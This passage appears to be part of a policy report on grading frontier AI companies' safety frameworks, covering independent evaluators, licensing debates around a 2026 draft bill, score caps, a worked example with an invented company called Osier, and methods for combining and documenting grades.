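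One test of an outside AI review is whether someone has to respond to it. OpenAI's follow-up to METR's advice on gpt-oss is a modest example of such a response. METR's early pilots fail this test. They ran under confidentiality agreements, and nobody formally expected them to inform a deployment decision. A company could have received an alarming result and carried on without responding.

Giving reviewers the power to block a release could make staff less candid, so the grader shouldn't insist on it. A company can pass by promising to respond publicly to every finding within, say, 30 days, and to fix or explain serious ones before its next major release. Clear standards make this easier. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) notes that an assessment against a defined standard can be used to require repairs or decide whether a product may go on the market, which is hard to do with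 a reviewer's general impressions.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

Who may review a frontier model became a political fight in October 2026. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies' models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

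Critics objected that almost anyone could register. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the draft contains no standards or licensing for them and would never allow the Commerce Department to set any. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim contrasts the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would also require independent audits. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

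Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The draft's lack of standards for evaluators is odd because Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to develop qualified evaluators by "setting standards for them" and making sure they have funding and access.

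There are better arguments against licensing than the ones Anthropic gave in public. A licence works best when a profession agrees on its methods, as accountants largely do. A licensing office set up today might require methods that are out of date in a year, or favour big firms that are good at paperwork over small ones that understand the models. It would also let the government of the day decide who may criticise whom. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly to protect itself after its treatment by a "capricious executive branch". A company in that position might reasonably worry about political control of evaluators.

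Auditors in Gujarat competed on price until they charged less for a report than the required work cost, which is almost exactly what Bullock predicts for AI. But these auditors already had degrees and certificates, and they risked losing their certificates and their clients. Certification didn't keep them honest while the plants chose and paid them. A licence can deal with incompetence but does little to make auditors independent, so Congress could pass a strict licensing law and still get lenient audits.

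The critics are right about the draft, though. Self-certification is no evidence of competence, so a grader should give no credit for it. Congress could require something lighter than a full licence, such as minimum qualifications, a public record of each evaluator's past reviews, and random rechecks. The rechecks would probably help most, since they would expose a careless evaluator whatever its qualifications.

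### Four views of what deserves credit

People who agree on all six tests can still disagree about how much credit an imperfect review should get.

Some think publication is a sufficient first step. It costs little, doesn't require a profession of auditors, and gives journalists, researchers and rival companies something to check. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed California's SB 53, which legally requires practices that leading companies already follow. But by June 2026, Anthropic wanted to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", according to Quartz (2026). Publication may have been the right place to start even if it is no longer enough.

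Others favour starting with procedural reviews. Homewood and colleagues argue that companies can use methods from other industries to manage the main difficulties. By doing a simple review first, the company also learns to keep records and reviewers learn how AI developers work, which prepares both for a harder one. But everyone may settle for the simple version, and Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments could become box-ticking exercises.

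A stricter group would give credit only for independent audits with deep access and legal force. They can cite the evidence from Gujarat, the work of Casper and colleagues, and how easily companies have rewritten their voluntary promises. If a company can choose its reviewer, limit what it sees and ignore the result, it is hard to say what the review adds. In practice, though, almost every company would score zero under this standard for the next few years, and one that lets METR interview its staff would get the same mark as one that admits no outside reviewers.

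The last group worries that if nobody can reliably measure whether a model is dangerous, an official-looking audit may make the public less careful without making the model any safer. Homewood and colleagues take this risk seriously, since a company that wrongly passes a review may also become less careful. But the argument proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because auditors in an immature profession can still check whether a company switched its safeguards on and can state in their reports what they don't know.

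Evidence could move people on each of these questions:

| View | Would look stronger if | Would look weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Publication is a sufficient first step | Outsiders regularly caught serious problems from published documents alone | Reviewers kept finding important facts that the documents left out |
| Procedural reviews are worth doing now | Companies that began with them moved on to deeper reviews | Companies stopped there, or passed shortly before a serious breach |
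| Only deep, legally required audits deserve credit | The first Illinois audits found breaches that voluntary reviews had missed | Voluntary reviews of the same companies had already found them |
| Immature reviews give false comfort | Separate teams with the same evidence reached opposite conclusions | Separate teams agreed, and found errors that someone had planted to test them |

METR's reviews have repeatedly turned up facts that were missing from Anthropic's public reports, which is strong evidence against relying on publication alone. A company could test reviewers by giving two teams the same risk report with five deliberate mistakes in it and publishing how many each team found. This would take few resources, and nobody seems to have tried it on reviewers of frontier AI.

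Until more evidence comes in, it makes sense to give partial credit for a procedural review or a short visit from competent testers. Either is better than nothing, and a rubric that gives them no credit, or too much, leaves companies with no reason to take the next step.

### Capping the score

Averaging the six tests doesn't work well, because a reviewer can score highly without being able to find anything that an ordinary reader couldn't. A reviewer that was independent, competent and free to publish, with the right scope and a company obliged to respond, would get full marks on five tests. If the company showed it nothing but a public document, it would get zero for access but still average 83%.

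A cap fixes this by setting the highest grade that a review can earn while it fails a particular test. The caps shouldn't all be equally low:

- **Independence, access or competence:** These deserve the lowest cap, because a review that fails any of them may not have been able to find or report a problem.
- **Freedom to publish or consequence:** The cap can be somewhat higher. A private review may still help a company to fix things, and a public one that the company ignores still informs everyone else.
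- **Scope:** The review can earn full credit for what it covered and none for anything else.

With caps, a company also has to fix the weakest part of a review first to raise its grade. An average would let it make up for a reviewer's poor access by publishing a longer summary or adding a well-known name to the team, but under a cap neither helps until the reviewer sees more. The company would also gain nothing by commissioning five weak reviews instead of one good one.

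The main danger is that one harsh judgment could cancel the credit for a good review. For example, METR's use of free model access is a minor conflict of interest. A grader who treated it as a failure of independence would score METR's work as low as a paid consultant's. The grader should therefore cap scores only for clear failures and deduct a little for minor ones.

Graders also need a rule for missing information. Companies often don't disclose who paid a reviewer or what the reviewer was allowed to see, and giving them the benefit of the doubt rewards them for keeping quiet. It is fairer to ask the company first, allow a few weeks for an answer, and, if none comes, apply the same cap as for a failure, with a note that the grader will lift the cap if the company provides the information.

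## Turning the findings into a grade, with a worked example

Two graders can agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades, because rubrics count different things and combine them in different ways. Suppose that an invented company, Osier, published version 1.0 of its framework on 1 September 2026, with five clauses on disclosure and outside review:

1. Publication: "On or before the day we release a model, we will publish a system card with our reasons for release and the results of every test that bears on a threshold."
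2. Threshold review: "Before we decide that a model is below a threshold, we may ask outside experts to comment on our test plan."
3. Notification: "We will tell the US and UK government AI institutes within 72 hours of finding that any model, released or not, has crossed a threshold."
4. Audit: "Every year, an independent firm will review whether we have followed this framework, and we will publish a summary of its findings."
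5. Redaction: "We may remove sensitive information from anything we publish."

Osier released one model that October and published a full system card the same day. It didn't ask anyone to comment on its test plan, but it let two outside groups that it didn't pay test the model with the filters off for two weeks before release, although its framework didn't require this. None of its models has crossed a threshold, and its first audit isn't due until September 2027.

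### Scoring the text alone

Stelling and colleagues score only what a framework commits a company to, so nothing Osier did in October counts. Each of their four dimensions is worth 25% of the total and contains weighted categories, which contain weighted criteria. A grader multiplies these weights to find a criterion's share of the total. The criterion on external auditors, for example, is half of the audit category, which is 20% of risk governance, which is 25% of the total, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5%.

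The table does this for all the criteria on disclosure and outside review. (A risk model is an account of how an AI system could lead to harm, step by step.)

| What the criteria cover | Share of total | Osier's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders look for unknown risks | 1.5% | 0% | No clause |
| Outsiders check the risk models | 2% | 0% | No clause |
| Outsiders vet or repeat capability tests | 1.5% | 5% | 10% for vetting, since Osier only "may" ask for comments; 0% for repeating tests |
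| Outsiders vet or repeat tests of safeguards | 3% | 0% | No clause |
| The company shares test results | 1.25% | 64% | 75% for publication and prompt notice, without results for safeguards; 0% for letting reviewers publish freely |
| External auditors | 2.5% | 75% | Firm, yearly and independent, but nothing on what the auditor can see |
| The company reports on risks and governance, and shares information | 1.25% | 42% | 75% for risks; 0% for governance; 50% for telling governments, but not other companies, about crossed thresholds |
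| Total | 13% | 25% | |

Osier earns about 3.3 of the 13 points. Some of these scores are debatable. A stricter grader might cut the 75% for sharing results to 50%, because Osier can remove anything it considers sensitive. That would lower its total by less than 0.3 points out of 100.

Transparency and outside scrutiny make up a small share of the overall grade, and that is a bigger problem than any single score. A company that promised nothing on any of these criteria could still score 87% overall. The share depends on which criteria the grader counts. Including the criterion on using and publishing risk models, for instance, would add 4 points to the share.

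The 13% also leaves out two criteria on outside verification, one for security and one for safeguards against misuse. This is because a company's verification score can replace the score for its own measures and evidence if the verification score is higher. The two categories where this can happen carry 8.75% of the total, so a company could gain a lot from strong verification, but none of the twelve companies scored high enough on it to benefit.

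The weights also affect the ranking. Anthropic comes first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. On the 13 points for disclosure and outside review, Anthropic is still first with 48% of the available points, but G42 gets 39% and OpenAI 35%. Someone who mainly wants to know which companies let outsiders check their work would put G42 second, but would need to bear in mind that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

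### The same company under the other two rubrics

Alaga and colleagues have two criteria for assurance, and Osier does poorly on the one for transparency. The framework's clauses are short and mostly clear, though it doesn't define "sensitive". But another company couldn't carry out the framework from its text, because Osier doesn't specify who makes a threshold decision or what an audit summary must contain. Osier also gives no reasons for its choices. A D seems about right, since it means that a framework partially satisfies the criterion and has major areas for improvement, but a lenient grader could give a C.

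Osier's grade for external scrutiny depends on whether the grader counts promises or practice. Osier promises a yearly audit, which covers one of the two indicators. It doesn't promise the other, expert review of whether the framework is effective, so its promises deserve about a C. In practice, Osier has had neither an audit nor an expert review, so it gets an F for now, though the grader should note that the audit isn't overdue.

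The Future of Life Institute's panel grades whole domains, not single indicators, but provisional letters for four indicators make the comparison easier:

- **Independent review of safety evaluations: F.** No outsider checked Osier's own tests or its interpretation of them.
- **External testing before release: B.** Two groups without financial ties had useful access, but only for two weeks.
- **Risk governance: C-.** Osier promises an audit and public reporting, but names nobody who is responsible for decisions about risk.
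- **Incident reporting and government notification: B.** The trigger and deadline are good. Osier doesn't promise to report incidents, though, and has sent no notices yet.

The rubrics treat the same clauses very differently:

| | Alaga and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Part of a D for transparency | 64% for sharing results | Evidence for several indicators |
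| Threshold review | No credit | 5% | F |
| Notification | No indicator | Part of two criteria | B |
| Audit | C as a promise, F in practice | 75% | Part of a C- |
| Redaction | Part of a D for transparency | No criterion | No indicator |
| Outside testing in October | No indicator | Not counted | B |

The graders all agree that Osier's threshold review is very weak, so that finding doesn't depend on the choice of rubric. They disagree most about notification. Osier's clause covers unreleased models and has a short deadline, which few real companies offer, yet a grader using Alaga and colleagues' rubric has no obvious place to credit it. The Future of Life Institute gives Osier a lot of credit for the October tests, while Stelling and colleagues give it none because Osier never promised them. Both choices make sense, since the tests made the October release safer but Osier could skip them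 next time without breaking its framework.

### Averages, products and weights

The rule for combining separate scores can decide which company gets the highest grade. Suppose two frameworks get scores from 0 to 1 on the three categories that Alaga and colleagues use: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance.

| | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average | Product |
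|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.036 |
| Framework Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.064 |

X ranks above Y when the scores are averaged, because its good scores elsewhere make up for having almost no outside checks. Multiplying the scores puts Y ahead, since X's 0.1 for assurance reduces the product of its other scores by 90%, compared with only 60% for Y.

Alaga and colleagues prefer not to give an overall grade, but they suggest a possible formula for people who want one:

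(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

They offer it as a way to weight some categories more heavily and discourage low scores. The formula does discourage low scores, but the weights have no effect on the ranking. Multiplication can be done in any order, so the formula equals w₁w₂w₃ × (effectiveness × adherence × assurance), and w₁w₂w₃ is the same number for every framework. If a grader triples the weight on assurance, X rises from 0.036 to 0.108 and Y from 0.064 to 0.192, so Y stays ahead by the same proportion.

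Weights do matter if the grader uses them as exponents:

effectivenessᵃ × adherenceᵇ × assuranceᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

With equal exponents, Y scores higher than X, by 0.40 to 0.33. With exponents of 0.4 for effectiveness, 0.4 for adherence and 0.2 for assurance, X scores higher, by 0.42 to 0.40. X's scores on effectiveness and adherence are each 1.5 times Y's, and Y's score on assurance is four times X's. If c is the exponent for assurance, X scores higher overall whenever 1.5¹⁻ᶜ is greater than 4ᶜ, which is when c is below about 0.23.

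With a weighted average, Y can win only if assurance gets more than 40% of the weight. Assurance gets 13% in Stelling and colleagues' rubric, and at that weight X wins under both rules. A grader who wants outside checks to affect the ranking should therefore consider the weight as well as the formula.

Multiplying scores also causes problems. If an F counts as zero, a company with one F and otherwise straight As gets the same total as a company with all Fs. The grader can set a minimum such as 0.05, but the ranking may then depend on that arbitrary number. Multiplying also makes a gain at the bottom of the scale count for more than an equal gain at the top. On Stelling and colleagues' scale, going from a bare mention to a partial treatment raises a company's score from 10% to 25%. That would multiply its total by 2.5, while an improvement from 75% to 90% would multiply it by only 1.2.

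A deeper objection to multiplying by assurance is that assurance mostly affects how much outsiders can trust the other two scores. It makes sense to multiply effectiveness and adherence because both are needed to keep people safe, and a good framework does nothing if the company ignores it. But X might be the safer framework even if nobody outside can confirm it. A grader could multiply only effectiveness and adherence, which gives 0.36 for X and 0.16 for Y, and report assurance beside the result as a measure of confidence. Readers would then see that X looks better but on much weaker evidence, which they can't see from either 0.43 or 0.036.

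If a publisher insists on a single number, the grader should choose the rule for combining scores before seeing any of them. Otherwise, the grader could pick a rule that puts a preferred framework first. The grader should also say whether a different reasonable rule would change the ranking.

### Averages of averages

The Future of Life Institute averages twice, first across the experts who graded a domain and then across the six domains. How each expert weights the indicators can change a grade. Osier has an F for independent review and a B for outside testing, which are 0 and 3.0 on the Institute's scale. Weighting the two equally gives 1.5, between a D+ and a C-, while giving testing three-quarters of the weight raises the result to 2.25, close to a C+.

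Even if an expert weighs all the indicators in each domain equally, some of them have very little influence on the overall grade. Government notification is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so it would make up about 1.7% of the grade. Independent review is one of six indicators in its domain, so it would make up about 2.8%.

Converting the average into a letter can then make a tiny change look important. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. In July 2026, it gave OpenAI 2.28, which the report's scorecard lists as a C but its text calls a C+. Between editions, the Institute added two indicators and a new member joined the panel, so the drop of 0.03 is not evidence that OpenAI got worse.

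xAI fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, and from fourth place to seventh. That is harder to dismiss, but xAI also didn't return the Institute's survey in 2026, so the panel had less information about it. Anyone who quotes one of these grades should give the edition and the numerical score with it.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the grades. In a survey, independent experts fill in a questionnaire separately. In a Delphi study, they do the same, then read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, discuss it in a workshop, and may change their grades. In an audit, a team examines the company from the inside and uses the rubric as its standard.

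| | Survey | Delphi study | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Higher, since workshops are hard to arrange | Usually the highest |
| Private information | None | None | Confidential documents, interviews and site visits |
| Agreement between graders | Visible in the spread of grades | Usually greater after discussion | Unknown if there is only one team |
| Main weakness | The questionnaire may miss nuance | Experts may defer to a prominent colleague | It depends on the company's cooperation |

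Limited expert time restricts how detailed the grades can be. An expert who applied all seven of Alaga and colleagues' criteria to twelve frameworks would have to give 84 grades. Grading all 21 indicators would take 252, which is partly why Alaga and colleagues recommend grading only the criteria. Few people have the expertise, and those who do are busy. Even a limited audit takes far more resources than this kind of grading.

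A survey has one advantage over an audit for grading transparency, which depends on whether outsiders can understand what a company has promised. Survey respondents are outsiders, while an auditor who has spent a month talking to staff may not notice that a clause is unclear, because they already know what the company meant. But an auditor can judge much better whether the company follows its framework, whether staff have enough time and money to do so, and whether an outside review took place.

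Averages can also hide disagreement. Four Cs average to a C, but so do two As and two Es. In Osier's case, one grader might read external scrutiny as a question about promises and give a C, while another reads it as a question about practice and gives an F. Their average falls between a D and an E, which neither of them believes is right. In a Delphi workshop, they would probably discover the misunderstanding within minutes and agree on a reading. In a survey, finding it requires reading the graders' written reasons.

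Agreement after a workshop isn't always a good sign, though. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards the views of leading experts rather than the best arguments. The organisers should publish the grades from before and after the workshop, so that readers can see who changed theirs and why.

The number of graders matters too. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveying more than 20 if possible. Suppose that experts' grades typically vary by one full letter. The average of 20 grades would then usually be within about 0.2 of a letter of a very large panel's average, and the average of seven within about 0.4. The Future of Life Institute has seven experts, and not all of them grade every domain. In July 2026, Anthropic got a B- for its framework and OpenAI got a C+, a gap of roughly 0.4 of a letter. Some of the error cancels out if the same people grade both companies, but a gap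 this small still isn't strong evidence that one framework is better.

Readers can't check this because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues explain their reasoning much more fully, but their researchers revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The final scores therefore don't show how much the researchers disagreed at first. Both groups could publish the initial spread of grades without naming anyone.

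With a small budget, a grader could survey as many experts as possible on the published text and hold a workshop only for the criteria on which they disagree most. The best use of any remaining money would be to audit a few commitments that outsiders can't check, such as whether Osier's safeguards were on when it said they were.

### The record to publish with a grade

A grade is much easier to challenge or reuse if the grader publishes the evidence for it. For each score, the minimum is a quotation, the score, the reason, the version of the document, and the date. Here is an entry for Osier:

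| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Osier's safety framework, version 1.0, 1 September 2026, with a saved copy |
| Criterion | External auditors, from Stelling and colleagues' rubric |
| Quotation | "Every year, an independent firm will review whether we have followed this framework" |
| Score | 75% for the promise; practice not yet graded, because the first audit is due in September 2027 |
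| Reason | The commitment is firm and yearly, but Osier doesn't specify what the auditor can see |
| What would raise the score | A list of the records and staff that the auditor can have access to |
| Date and graders | 5 December 2026; two graders, who began at 75% and 50% |
| Conflicts of interest | None |

The exact document matters because a company may have more than one. When Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic, it had both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. They graded the policy and explained that they chose it because it was more comprehensive. Without that note, someone who checked their scores against the other document could have thought the scores were wrong.

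For a score of zero, there may be nothing to quote, so the grader should list the places they looked and the words they searched for. It is worth sending the company a draft so that it can point to anything the grader missed. If the company supplies a passage that changes a score, the grader should record the old score, the new one and the passage.

Keeping such a record takes a lot of work. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words to support their 780 scores, about 130 words per score. A grader with less time can grade fewer criteria and still document each one properly. When Osier publishes version 1.1, the grader should add a new entry and keep the old one, so readers can tell whether the score changed because Osier rewrote the clause or because the grader changed their mind.
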